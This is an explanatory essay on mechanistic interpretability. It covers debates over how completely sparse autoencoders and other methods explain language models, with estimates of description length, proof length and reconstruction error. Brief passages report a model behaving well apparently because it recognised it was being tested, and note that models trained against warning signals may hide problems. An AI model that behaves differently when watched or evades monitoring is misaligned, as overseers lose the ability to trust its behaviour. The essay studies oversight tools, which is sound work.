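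Nanda suggested using hard multiple-choice questions and searching for a small set of components that would preserve most of the large model's advantage. Shlegeris objected that a list of components is not an explanation until someone can say what each one does, and Nanda agreed. Both sceptics expected the project to fail, and Greenblatt thought the project was much harder than anything the field had done.

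Arthur Conmy also argued for narrow tasks in the comments, writing that performance on all web text doesn't matter if researchers judge SAEs by how well they explain one specific task. Greenblatt accepted this reasoning. On APPS, a set of programming problems, he gave GPT-4's success rate on interview-level questions as 50% and GPT-3.5's as 20%, so an explanation that reached 40% would have to contain something GPT-3.5 lacked. But he thought it would be much harder to keep 80% of a model's performance on such a task than to recover 80% of its loss on web text. A program usually needs many correct steps, and one wrong step can make it fail.

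Conmy added that dangerous abilities might appear abruptly from one generation to the next. A patched version of the new model could then be the better guide to those abilities even if its loss were much higher than the original's. Greenblatt understood the intuition but doubted that it would make a qualitative difference.

Greenblatt also considered explaining only the safety-relevant components, to a standard above 98%. He worried that those components take their inputs from the rest of the model, so it seems very hard to explain them that well without understanding many others. He was equally doubtful that the problem would shrink as models grew, and expected bigger models to be harder to explain. The hope that it would shrink rests on diminishing returns to compute, which mean that the same percentage of performance corresponds to a larger share of compute in a small model than in a large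 one, and that today's low scores would improve with scale.

### Is partial understanding enough?

People can already rule out some problematic reasoning by reading a model's chain of thought, the steps it writes out before answering, even though they understand little of the computation behind it. Greenblatt thought a list of SAE features might conceivably serve the same purpose. But he saw no particular reason to expect the dangerous part of the computation to appear in the list rather than in what the SAE leaves out, and he wanted researchers to test the idea directly.

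Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, made a more specific proposal in the comments. He guessed that most people in the field don't rely on explaining nearly all of a model's performance, even if they sometimes say they do. The use he cared about most was finding out whether a model believes a statement. Suppose the model has one feature for "this is true" and another for "humans believe this", and the two agree on every example people can label. A probe trained on those examples might follow either feature, and nobody could tell which until the probe was tested on a true statement that people reject.

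Marks suggested finding all the features that classify the labelled examples correctly, and accepting a statement only if every one of them classifies it as true. Alternatively, researchers could look at where each feature gets its input and discard any that depend on reasoning about other people. He cited an experiment with Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird. The experimenters worked out roughly which attention heads in an image model dealt with texture, colour or location. They then removed the heads most likely to carry the misleading clue, and the classifier generalised better without any new labels.

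Greenblatt found the idea reasonable overall, though he couldn't imagine it greatly reducing the danger from very powerful models. He thought a search might fail by turning up some 30,000 features, all a little like truth and none exactly matching it. Requiring all the features to agree works only for a short list. If each of 100 features correctly accepts 99% of true statements and their mistakes are independent, all 100 together accept only 37%. He also thought the origins of the features might look equally suspicious, or that the model might have no prominent feature for truth at all. He guessed that Waterbirds was easy enough for the model to still do after a substantial part of it was removed.

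He then asked why choosing a feature should work better than training a probe, since both fit the labelled examples. The extra information might come from the connections, but researchers could inspect a probe's connections too. Marks hadn't considered that option and said he would be excited if it worked. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, another commenter, described a case where a probe would fail. Suppose a model lies whenever any of several features is active, and in the training data, one of them is almost always active alongside others. A probe may never pick up that feature, while someone who reads the weights could see that it matters.

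By the end of this exchange, the disagreement was no longer about how much of the whole model people must explain. Marks's proposal could succeed even with a very low score on Greenblatt's scale, as long as the few features involved had specific and accurate labels.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, likewise doubted that interpretability needed 99% to be useful. He noted that circuits stop being small at that standard because they have to include a large fraction of the model. He guessed that models really are that messy, so better methods would not remove the problem. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, blamed primitive methods and expected better ones to remove it. Both accepted that existing methods fell far short. Shah's view supports looking for uses that tolerate a large unexplained remainder, rather than developing methods to explain it, as Wentworth's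 view would favour.

### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Nanda moved closer to Shah's view. By July 2025, when Robert Wiblin interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he regarded interpretability as one useful safety tool among many. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which his Google DeepMind team published that December, explains why the team changed course. The team now measures progress on "proxy tasks", such as extracting a goal that other researchers have trained into a model.

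The post's main example is Anthropic's evaluation of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had fallen to 0%, apparently because it recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted the direction, the rate rose to about 8%. They had learned something important about the model while understanding very little of it. However, the direction might also have carried some misaligned content, in which case the intervention itself would have caused part of the increase. The DeepMind team didn't think this had happened, but said researchers should check for it.

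Google DeepMind's evidence on the facts behind Greenblatt's bet gave little support to the ambitious programme. The team reported that SAEs leave a significant error that shows no sign of going away, and that larger SAEs find new concepts that smaller ones missed. It thinks networks have some legible structure, which shows the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. Past successes came from the legible structure, and the team is content to work with that and ignore the heuristics or limit their effects. The team thanks Shlegeris and Greenblatt, among others, for making some of its points earlier.

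The team also questioned the value of scores like Greenblatt's. It wrote that perfect reconstruction would be fantastic, but asked what anyone could do with an error that was lower but still not zero. Training compute recovered makes such an error meaningful by measuring how good the patched model is, but it doesn't answer that practical question. The post recommends judging even ambitious reverse engineering by its results on tasks. By that standard, a method could win the bet against Greenblatt and still not be worth the research effort.

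Some readers thought this gave up too much. One commenter argued that the greatest scientific advances come from open-ended curiosity, and that neither Newton nor Darwin could have planned for the consequences of his theory. Another replied that nearly all progress is incremental and that such work can substantially reduce risk. A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, accepts that a tool for answering questions about activations may be useful, but denies that this amounts to understanding a mechanism. It asks researchers to be honest about which they are pursuing.

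Leo Gao of OpenAI, who led the work on TopK SAEs, defended the original goal four days after the DeepMind post. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he compares pragmatic methods to finding a software fault by printing a few values at a time. A debugger shows the program's whole state, so it quickly exposes wrong assumptions that the programmer didn't know about. He expects full understanding to help in the same way when a model's outward behaviour can't settle a question, such as whether it is scheming. He also expects full understanding to carry over better to future systems, because people who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will fail.

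Gao's preferred measure of feature quality is essentially Greenblatt's test without the threshold. He admits that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest measures anyone can think of, so the field has to make progress on weaker ones. He considers this healthy because the field will not run out of harder tests. So in December 2025 Gao, a leading advocate of the ambitious goal, did not claim that any method was close to it.

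One commenter said people can't fully understand an AI system because it contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. A person might instead look up the relevant detail for each question, but to be certain of the answer, they would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it. This is close to Greenblatt's worry about the huge program. The commenter also asked why the work should be called ambitious if researchers settle for good but fallible arguments.

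Another reader gave a reason to keep trying even if complete understanding is out of reach. When developers use a warning signal to select or train models, they favour models that don't trigger it, including models in which the problem is only better hidden. With a deeper explanation, developers might find the cause and correct it directly, and the explanation might be harder for a model to evade. This reader thought ambitious work could still succeed in time, partly because AI systems may be able to do much of it.

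## How short can an accurate explanation be?

Greenblatt's bet requires explanations to be both short and accurate, but in the thread under *Sparsify* he argued that a full explanation of a network's behaviour probably can't be much shorter than the network itself. A 10-terabyte model would then need an explanation of about 10 terabytes, roughly the length of 10 million copies of *Moby-Dick* in plain text. Greenblatt allowed that human concepts might shorten this by a factor of 100, to 100,000 copies, because a reader who already knows what a sonnet is needs only the word. Sharkey accepted the estimate as reasonable.

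The bet is about components, which are smaller than whole models. Explaining a component with a thousandth of the parameters would take 10,000 copies of *Moby-Dick*, or 100 if human concepts shorten the explanation a hundredfold, as Greenblatt allowed. A hundred copies contain about 21 million words, which would take 1,400 hours to read at 250 words a minute. One layer of a small model, GPT-2 small, has about 7 million weights, which take up 14 megabytes at two bytes each, as much as 12 copies of *Moby-Dick*. The same hundredfold reduction would leave about 25,000 words, the length of a short book.

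### Three different lengths

The length of an SAE's explanation can be measured in at least three ways: by the size of the SAE's weights, the number of features active on one input, or the number of words needed to label the features. People arguing about whether an SAE gives a short explanation often mix these up.

An explanation that includes a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) weights is usually no shorter than the layer it explains. GPT-2 small has activations with 768 entries, so an SAE with 32,768 features needs an encoder and a decoder of about 25 million weights each. The total of 50 million is seven times the size of the layer. The SAE also doesn't replace the layer, since explaining how one set of features leads to the next still requires the layer's own weights or a transcoder.

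The list of active features is much shorter. A typical SAE on GPT-2 small has about 65 features active at each token. At 20 words per label, describing the activation at one token and one place in the model takes about 1,300 words.

The full set of labels is still long. At 20 words each, labels for the 16 million features that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-4 would total 320 million words, about 1,500 times the length of *Moby-Dick*. Reading them full time would take a person more than ten years. Those labels would cover only one place in the model, and even perfect labels would be unlikely to recover more of the training compute than the SAE itself, which recovered about 10%.

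### What does the description describe?

Erik Jenner, another AI safety researcher, objected in the thread that SAEs don't obviously shorten the description. They make features sparser, but they also add features and raise the loss. He thought the shortest program with the same loss probably looks nothing like a neural network, and saw no reason why SAEs would come much closer to it. If Sharkey would accept a much higher loss to get a shorter description, he could simply train a smaller model.

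Sharkey replied that an explanation should describe the network together with its data. If a network computes in superposition, its computation depends on which features are active in the input, so the weights alone don't show what it does. He agreed that an SAE with one feature for every example would be useless, because the description would grow in proportion to the dataset. But if researchers describe the regularities once, a new input that combines familiar circuits adds very little to the description. In his view, a smaller model that performed as well would need about as long a description of how it treats the data, because it would presumably do more of its computation in superposition.

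Greenblatt asked whether the combined object is really so much larger, since developers train on roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Sharkey thought its size was closer to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Stored as files, the tokens take up about 20 times as much space as the parameters, while a complete record of what each parameter did at each token would have around $10^{23}$ entries. Anyone with the weights and the text can recompute that record, so it contains no further information. Sharkey was right that the record is far too long to read, but its length doesn't make an SAE the shortest way to describe it.

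Jenner asked for a formal definition of description length and tried three himself. If any computer program counts as a description, the SAE description is much longer than the shortest program. If the description is a fixed arrangement of matrices and its length is the number of parameters, the SAE description is longer than the network itself. He thought SAEs had the best chance if length is the number of connections in an arithmetic circuit that approximates the network on the dataset, since features might be more sparsely connected than neurons, but he doubted that they would need fewer connections than the original network. Sharkey had no formal definition. Another commenter suggested using the length of a formal proof about the network's behaviour, and mentioned a forthcoming write-up.

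In Greenblatt's test, the person who predicts feature strengths has the input text, so the bits in the explanations count but those in the text don't. Sharkey's argument therefore helps only if a modest set of explanations works for a very large number of inputs.

### Bits per token

Six months later, *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) defined description length as the total number of bits one person would need to send a network's activations to another. The sender transmits the SAE's decoder once, and then the feature strengths for each token. The best SAE is the one that needs the fewest bits while keeping the error below a chosen limit, which can be a limit on the rise in the model's loss. Greenblatt's threshold could serve as that limit.

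If $k$ of $n$ features are active and each strength takes $B$ bits, the cost of one token is at most about

$$k\,(B + \log_2 n)$$

because the sender has to say which features are active and how strongly. The paper compares a public SAE for GPT-2 small with two extremes, using 7 bits per number. The SAE has 65 of its 25,000 features active at each token, which costs 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 activations directly costs 5,376. The other extreme is a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this, apparently because it multiplies the two terms that the formula adds. Adding them gives about 2,006, so the SAE still wins but by much less.

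The comparison is slightly biased in the SAE's favor, as the paper notes, because the SAE captures 93% of the variance while the other two codes are exact. The comparison also leaves out the decoder, which has 19 million numbers, or 134 million bits. The SAE's saving per token adds up to that many bits after about 34,000 tokens.

The paper doesn't consider sending GPT-2 small itself along with the text, which would let a receiver recompute every activation exactly. The network's 124 million parameters take about 2 billion bits at 16 bits each, and each token takes only 16 more. Beyond about 1.3 million tokens, this method uses fewer bits than the SAE. On a dataset of realistic size, the network is therefore a shorter description of its own activations than the SAE is, much as Jenner suspected.

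But a short description needn't explain anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a zip file doesn't obviously help anyone understand the original. They count a compression as an explanation only if it helps people understand. Training code is an even clearer example, because reading it doesn't show how the network works, even though a few thousand lines can reproduce the network's weights when combined with the training data and random seed.

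Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement they call independent additivity. People must be able to understand each feature without knowing which others are active, so that they can explain several features by combining the explanations of each one. Ordinary SAE decoders meet this condition mathematically because they add up fixed directions, but raw neurons don't meet it in practice because the meaning of one depends on the others.

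Within that limit, counting bits can lead to better dictionaries than counting active features. Suppose two properties are independent and each is present 10% of the time. An SAE can learn one feature for each, or split them into three features for "only the first", "only the second" and "both". Splitting lowers the average number of active features from 0.20 to 0.19, so a sparsity penalty favours it. But it increases the description length from 0.938 to 0.954 bits per token, so minimising description length favours two features. If the properties nearly always occur together, splitting also shortens the description.

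The paper's experiment used SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. Among SAEs with equal reconstruction error, those with many active features learned small fragments, and those with very few learned whole digits. The one with the shortest description learned pen strokes that several digits share. This is an appealing result, but a language model has far more to describe than ten digits. The paper also treats the feature strengths themselves as the explanation and leaves out the step of putting them into words. (Parameter decomposition, Sharkey's later method, also tries to minimise description length.)

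### Proofs

Two months after the thread, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested the idea of measuring explanations by proof length in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each model had one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 parameters. They found that the head pays more attention to larger numbers and copies whichever number it attends to.

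They then proved lower limits on each model's accuracy, using 102 strategies that relied on this explanation to different degrees. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the limit.

| Type of proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Run simplified inputs with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
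| Use the explanation of the head to skip most of those too | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The middle proof works because, if one of these models is right on every simplified version of an input, it is also right on the input itself. The shortest proof also relies on attention depending almost entirely on the size of the number attended to, and it assumes the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out.

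Shorter proofs needed more understanding, and among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be better for models that fitted the explanation more closely. Both results support using proof length as a measure of explanation. But the shortest proof in the table takes two million operations, about 250 per model parameter, and guarantees only 70% accuracy for models that are almost always right. Operations aren't the same as bits or words, so this doesn't confirm Greenblatt's estimate, but it offers no evidence that a proof could be much smaller than the network.

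Small errors were the biggest obstacle. The head's attention pattern comes from a product of several matrices, and a very simple approximation to that product is accurate. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately, they had to assume the errors combined in the worst possible way, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short, readable reason why random errors don't build up across layers. The problem would be much worse in a model with dozens of layers.

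*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) nevertheless presents compact proofs as a way to score the accuracy and simplicity of mechanistic explanations produced by any method, and cites two follow-up studies. Scoring explanations of large language models this way is still only a goal.

### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work on compact proofs, thinks proof is too strict a standard for large networks, because a proof must cover every way parts of the network might interact, even by accident. ARC prefers heuristic explanations, which give a best guess on the assumption that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. Mathematicians reason this way when they expect one in ten digits of π to be zero, although nobody has proved it. For the model that finds the largest of four numbers, ARC's heuristic estimate came much closer to the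 true accuracy than the proofs did.

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes a score in bits for such explanations:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise that remains given the explanation}$$

The first term counts the free choices in the explanation, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour still looks to someone who has read it. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight binary inputs and always outputs TRUE. The inputs have 256 possible combinations, so without an explanation, the behaviour is as surprising as 256 coin tosses all coming up heads.

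| What the explanation points out | Explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.3 | 107.3 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.2 | 107.2 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

In the last explanation, one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, so one of them is always TRUE. The pattern of NOT gates gives almost no benefit when it first appears, because describing it takes 15 bits and removes about 15. But the full explanation depends on that pattern and needs only seven more bits, so a researcher who dropped ideas that gave no immediate benefit would have stopped too early.

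This score can also be used to decide how long a manual should be. Adding text is worthwhile if it removes more bits of error than the text itself takes up. In the earlier worked example, lowering the patched model's loss from 2.124 to 2.013 raises the compute recovered from 10% to 75%. That saves 0.16 bits per token, or 28 gigabytes over 1.4 trillion tokens. By ARC's rule, this saving would justify adding an explanation as long as 23,000 copies of *Moby-Dick*. Where a network has simply memorised facts, even a lookup table is acceptable under the rule, provided that nothing shorter works.

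The method isn't ready to settle the bet. In the comments on *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, someone working on these explanations admitted that the accounting often remains "somewhat ambiguous or informal". ARC has since adopted a more concrete goal, which *Competing with sampling* set out in 2025. It wants algorithms that use an explanation to estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs, in about the same computing time. The explanation may be as long as the network, up to a constant factor, and just as unreadable to humans, because an algorithm reads it instead. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) had already hinted at this by considering network properties that have no compact explanation a person could understand.

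*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports an ARC method that clearly beats sampling, but only for networks with random, untrained weights. Trained networks are much harder. In January 2026 ARC's *AlgZoo* offered researchers a set of trained models with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, according to 4o4-ai's summary of *AlgZoo*. ARC's executive director wrote in *Returning to ARC* that it is very likely possible in principle to explain a model with trillions of parameters. He put the odds below 50-50 that finding such explanations is not much harder than training the model.

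### How much does a parameter hold?

Greenblatt's estimate counts all the bits on the disk, but a network may use far fewer. Researchers estimate how many it uses by training networks on random data, which has no patterns to learn, and calculating how much they memorise. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter for models in the GPT family.

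Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier figure of about 2 bits per parameter, from models trained on invented facts. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), another family of transformers stored about 0.8 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2 bits per parameter for small trainable additions to a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but calls this a lower bound, partly because training was short.

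At 16 bits per parameter, a 10-terabyte model has 5 trillion parameters. If each stores between 0.8 and 3.6 bits of information, the model could hold between 0.5 and 2.25 terabytes. English prose also takes up more space than its information requires. Ordinary software compresses *Moby-Dick* to less than half its size, so a copy contains perhaps half a megabyte of information. The model could therefore hold as much information as 1 million to 4.5 million copies. Greenblatt's figure of 10 million was probably too high by a factor of between two and ten, well below the factor of 100 he was willing to grant.

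The rest of the saving would have to come from what the reader already knows or can look up. Suppose a component recalls facts, and each answer is one of a million possible names. Writing out an answer takes about 20 bits. If the reader can use an encyclopedia, the explanation only has to identify which answers the model gets right. If it gets 90% right, that takes about 0.47 bits per fact, a saving of more than a factor of 40. But if the model has a specific wrong answer for each of the others, and the explanation has to include those answers, the length rises to about 2.5 bits per fact and the saving falls to a factor of eight. Greenblatt's factor of 100 looks generous but not absurd, at least for knowledge that people have already organised.

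Accuracy is expensive when a model's skill is spread over many rare facts and patterns. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* describes a theory that explains how models improve with size partly by Zipf's law, according to which the tenth most common item in a language appears about a tenth as often as the most common one. Suppose a model's whole advantage over its ablated version comes from a million items that follow this law, and each item helps equally whenever it appears. With the losses from the earlier worked example, an explanation that starts with the most common items would have to cover this many:

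| Training compute recovered | Loss recovered | Items explained |
|---|---|---|
| Far below 1% | 75% | 27,000 |
| 1% | 94.0% | 420,000 |
| 10% | 97.5% | 700,000 |
| 75% | 99.7% | 960,000 |

An explanation needs almost the entire list to reach Greenblatt's threshold, even though one with 3% of the items recovers three quarters of the loss and looks like a great success. Real models also learn general rules, such as grammar, that replace many separate items. If such rules account for most of the rare cases, these figures overstate the difficulty, but nobody knows how many they account for. If the rare cases are mostly arbitrary facts, no improvement to SAEs will make an accurate explanation short.

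### Short answers from a long manual

Greenblatt mentioned that perhaps nobody needs to write the manual out in full, because an AI system could produce the relevant part when someone asks a question. Sharkey also expected AI systems to do most of the work. Greenblatt found this plausible and thought ambitious bottom-up interpretability would probably need it, but he wanted people to acknowledge that a sparse description can still be enormous.

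Sharkey added that the necessary accuracy depends on the purpose. To check a model for deception, researchers might only have to recognise when the relevant circuits are active, which could mean explaining 0.0001% of the network. For a 10-terabyte model, that is 10 megabytes, or about eight copies of *Moby-Dick*, before using human concepts to shorten the explanation. He thought that methods meant to keep working even when a model is trained against them might require almost complete understanding.

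Whether an answer on demand would count as "succinct" depends on whether the limit applies to each explanation or to the total. The dialogue proposes explaining randomly chosen features, which suggests a limit on each explanation. Labels of 20 words would then be short enough, even if there were 16 million of them. Nobody would have to read all the labels to check their accuracy, because a program could run the substitution test.

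It is harder to check that an AI system has answered a question completely. Suppose it names 20 features that affect whether a model lies, out of 16 million. People can test those 20, but they also need to know that the system hasn't missed any others. If they examine 1,000 of the remaining features at random and find nothing relevant, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% matter, but that could still be as many as 48,000 features.

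## How much of a model's performance survives a sparse autoencoder?

Verbal explanations of SAE features normally can't recover more of a model's performance than the SAE does, because even perfect predictions of the feature strengths would only reproduce the SAE's reconstruction, including its errors. Researchers can therefore insert the SAE into the model and measure the loss to find a rough upper limit before they label any features.

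The limit is only rough because an encoder doesn't always choose the best strengths for its own dictionary. In the earlier three-number example, the sparsity penalty lowered the strength of "French text" from 3.0 to 2.9, so a person who guessed 3.0 from the label would have been more accurate than the SAE. The possible gain seems small. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) replaced the encoders of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 9B with a slower search for better strengths. With the same number of active features, the unexplained variance fell by only 3 to 5%.

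### GPT-4 with one SAE inserted

Gao and colleagues measured the limit for GPT-4. They trained an SAE with 16 million features on residual stream activations from 40 billion tokens, taken five sixths of the way through the model. They chose a late layer because it should contain many features, but not one so late that it only serves to predict the next token. The SAE had to reconstruct everything the earlier layers had passed on to that point.

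Much of the dictionary in very large SAEs tends to consist of dead features, which stop activating during training. In some of the team's tests, up to 90% of features died. The team mostly solved this by starting each feature's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction and adding a training term that makes dead features reconstruct what the live ones miss. Only 7% of the features in the largest SAE were dead.

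OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) reports that GPT-4 with this SAE inserted had the loss of a model trained with "roughly 10x less compute", or about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss added by setting the activations to zero. The two figures are compatible. In the earlier worked example, recovering 10% of the compute means a rise in loss of 0.124 nats. If that is the remaining 1.8% of the increase from zeroing, then zeroing adds about 6.9 nats. That is plausible, since a model that guesses evenly among 100,000 tokens has a loss of 11.5 nats.

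Outsiders can't check the 10% figure, because they would need GPT-4's losses and those of smaller models trained in the same way. The figure could be too low as a limit for SAEs in general, because the team ran out of compute before the SAE had finished improving. The late layer may also have been an unfavourable choice, since in GPT-2 small the same kind of substitution did more damage in later layers.

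Other choices probably made the result look better. The team used passages of only 64 tokens, much shorter than the texts GPT-4 ordinarily reads, and found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct. The test also used the features' true strengths rather than strengths predicted from labels. Gao and colleagues admitted that many GPT-4 features were still active on texts with no single theme, so labels for those features would predict their strengths badly.

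In the worked example, the increase in loss would have to shrink from 0.124 to 0.013 nats, by a factor of more than nine, to raise the share of compute recovered from 10% to Greenblatt's threshold of 75%. The example also has only one substitution, whereas his threshold is for the whole model. If the increases in loss from separate substitutions add together, two substitutions as harmful as this one would leave about 2% of the compute, and ten would leave 0.002%.

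### What happens as the dictionary grows

A natural reply is that 16 million features are too few. Gao and colleagues studied how the error falls with size, using a normalised error, which is the share of the variance that the SAE leaves unexplained. For SAEs that get the lowest error from a fixed training budget, they fitted

$$\text{error} = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

where $C$ is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of what OpenAI spent on pretraining GPT-4. A hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute gives an error of 0.24. If the curve still holds that far out, spending as much on the SAE as on GPT-4 itself would give 0.15.

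They fitted another formula to SAEs that they trained until the error stopped falling. It depends on the number of features $n$ and the number active at each token, $k$:

$$\text{error} = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

Adding features to the SAE shrinks the left-hand term towards zero but leaves the right-hand term unchanged.

| Features in the dictionary | Error with 32 active | Error with 128 active |
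|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 16.8 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 1 billion | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 trillion | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.18 |

These are predictions for GPT-4. The fit excludes the SAE with 16 million features because the team couldn't train it for long enough, so the lower rows are extrapolations from much smaller dictionaries.

The constant term surprised the team, because a large enough SAE can in principle reconstruct any activation. Their best guess was that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that some may be close to random noise. To test how well SAEs reconstruct noise, they trained some on random vectors with 768 entries, the same size as GPT-2 small's activations. The error fell as $n^{-0.04}$, compared with about $n^{-0.26}$ for the real activations. At those rates, halving the error takes 14 times as many features for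 real activations and over 30 million times as many for noise. If this is right, larger SAEs would keep reducing the error that the constant represents, but too slowly for any SAE of practical size to remove it.

The formulas can also be used to roughly estimate how much training compute an unlimited dictionary would recover. Gao and colleagues found that the model's loss rises as a power of the SAE's error when only the dictionary's size varies. The table below starts from their 10% result, uses the worked example's constants, and takes the starting error to be 0.30 or 0.23, as the second formula predicts for 16.8 million features. It shows the results if the rise in loss is proportional to the error or to the error squared.

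| Remaining error | Compute recovered, proportional | Compute recovered, squared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (32 active features) | 20% | 33% |
| 0.18 (128 active features) | 16% | 24% |
| 0.09 (constant in the compute formula) | 37–46% | 67–78% |

The estimate comes close to 75% only under the most favourable assumptions, which require an infinite dictionary for a single place in the model. It is a crude estimate, because the real SAE had not finished training and so probably had a higher error than the formula predicts and more room to improve. The difference between 0.09 and 0.20 also suggests that the data don't determine the constant very precisely. But on these figures, making the same kind of SAE bigger is unlikely to be enough, and an improved design would have to lower the constant.

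Letting more features be active helps a little. With 512 active at each token, the constant falls to 0.16. At 20 words per label, though, describing one token's activation would take about 10,000 words, which is hard to call succinct. As $k$ approaches the number of entries in the activation, reconstruction becomes trivial and the formula no longer applies.

Bigger language models are also harder to reconstruct. With 32 active features, the larger models in a series built like GPT-4 needed a larger dictionary to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. This trend makes the threshold harder to meet on newer models that are larger than GPT-4, which came out in 2023.

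### The cost of a complete dictionary

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), published two weeks before OpenAI's results, described three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The SAEs took activations from the residual stream halfway through the model and used the older design with a sparsity penalty.

| Features | Dead features | Live features |
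|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million |

Each SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained on Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, with fewer than 300 features active at a typical token. Converting that into training compute requires a scaling curve and the model's loss with the SAE's reconstruction patched in, and Anthropic didn't even disclose Sonnet's size. The researchers believed that shrinkage from the sparsity penalty significantly harmed the SAEs, so a later design would probably have done better.

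The dictionaries left out concepts that Sonnet knew. It could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but even the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. The team checked 100 to 200 examples each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that common concepts nearly always had a feature while rare ones usually didn't. The dividing line was a frequency close to one over the number of live features, so an SAE with 12 million live features had about an even chance of including a concept that appeared once in 12 million tokens. For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, the team would expect to need about a billion live features.

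The compute needed to train an SAE is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training tokens. If an SAE has to see each concept a fixed number of times to learn it, the tokens must grow in proportion to the features, so the compute grows with the square of the number of features. Going from 12 million live features to a billion would then take about 7,000 times the compute. Gao and colleagues found a slower increase for GPT-4, where the tokens needed grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$ for $n$ features, which would reduce the factor to about 1,500. But they noted that this trend can't continue forever, since the number of tokens per feature would approach zero.

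Size is also a problem. An SAE with a billion features, trained on a residual stream as wide as GPT-3's, would have about 25 trillion weights, 140 times as many as GPT-3 itself, and would cover only one place in the model. Templeton and colleagues thought they were quite likely orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, and they expected that finding them all, in every layer, would take much more compute than training the model. They concluded that the field needs much more efficient methods, such as SAEs that use only part of their dictionary for each input or that learn rare features from less data. OpenAI likewise estimated that a full map of a leading model's concepts might require billions or trillions of features.

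An SAE could represent a concept that has no feature of its own by combining other features. Anthropic's example is New York City, which could be represented by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state". An SAE therefore doesn't necessarily need a separate feature for every concept the model knows to recover 75% of the compute, but the combinations must be accurate enough for later layers to use. For example, a feature for London and another for streets won't be enough to predict the name of a particular street.

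### What the reconstruction leaves out

Engels and colleagues studied the error itself, using public collections of SAEs for two Gemma models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They first asked how much of the error a linear function of the original activation could predict. Suppose an SAE always returns one entry of the activation at half its true size. The error is then half of that entry, and multiplying the activation by a suitable matrix gives it exactly. An error that appears only when two properties occur together is not a linear function of the activation.

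A linear function predicted about half of the SAEs' error on average, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the SAE. This suggests that SAEs largely fail to learn some directions in the activations. Large SAEs also had the most trouble with the same tokens as small ones, so a researcher with a new design could use small SAEs, which take less compute, to forecast how a large one would do.

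For a fixed number of active features, the linear part of the error shrank as the dictionary grew, as one would expect if it contains features missing from the dictionary. In the middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed about the same as the dictionary grew more than tenfold. In some other layers it fell somewhat, but there were too few SAEs to be sure. If the nonlinear part does stay constant, it could account for part of the constant term that Gao and colleagues found in different models. Linear error may also contribute, because in a projection for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, some of it remained at any dictionary size.

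Engels and colleagues tested whether the two parts differ by training a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on the nonlinear part left 59%. Machine-written labels were also about five percentage points less accurate for the features from the nonlinear part. These modest differences fit the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered features, but it could still contain some.

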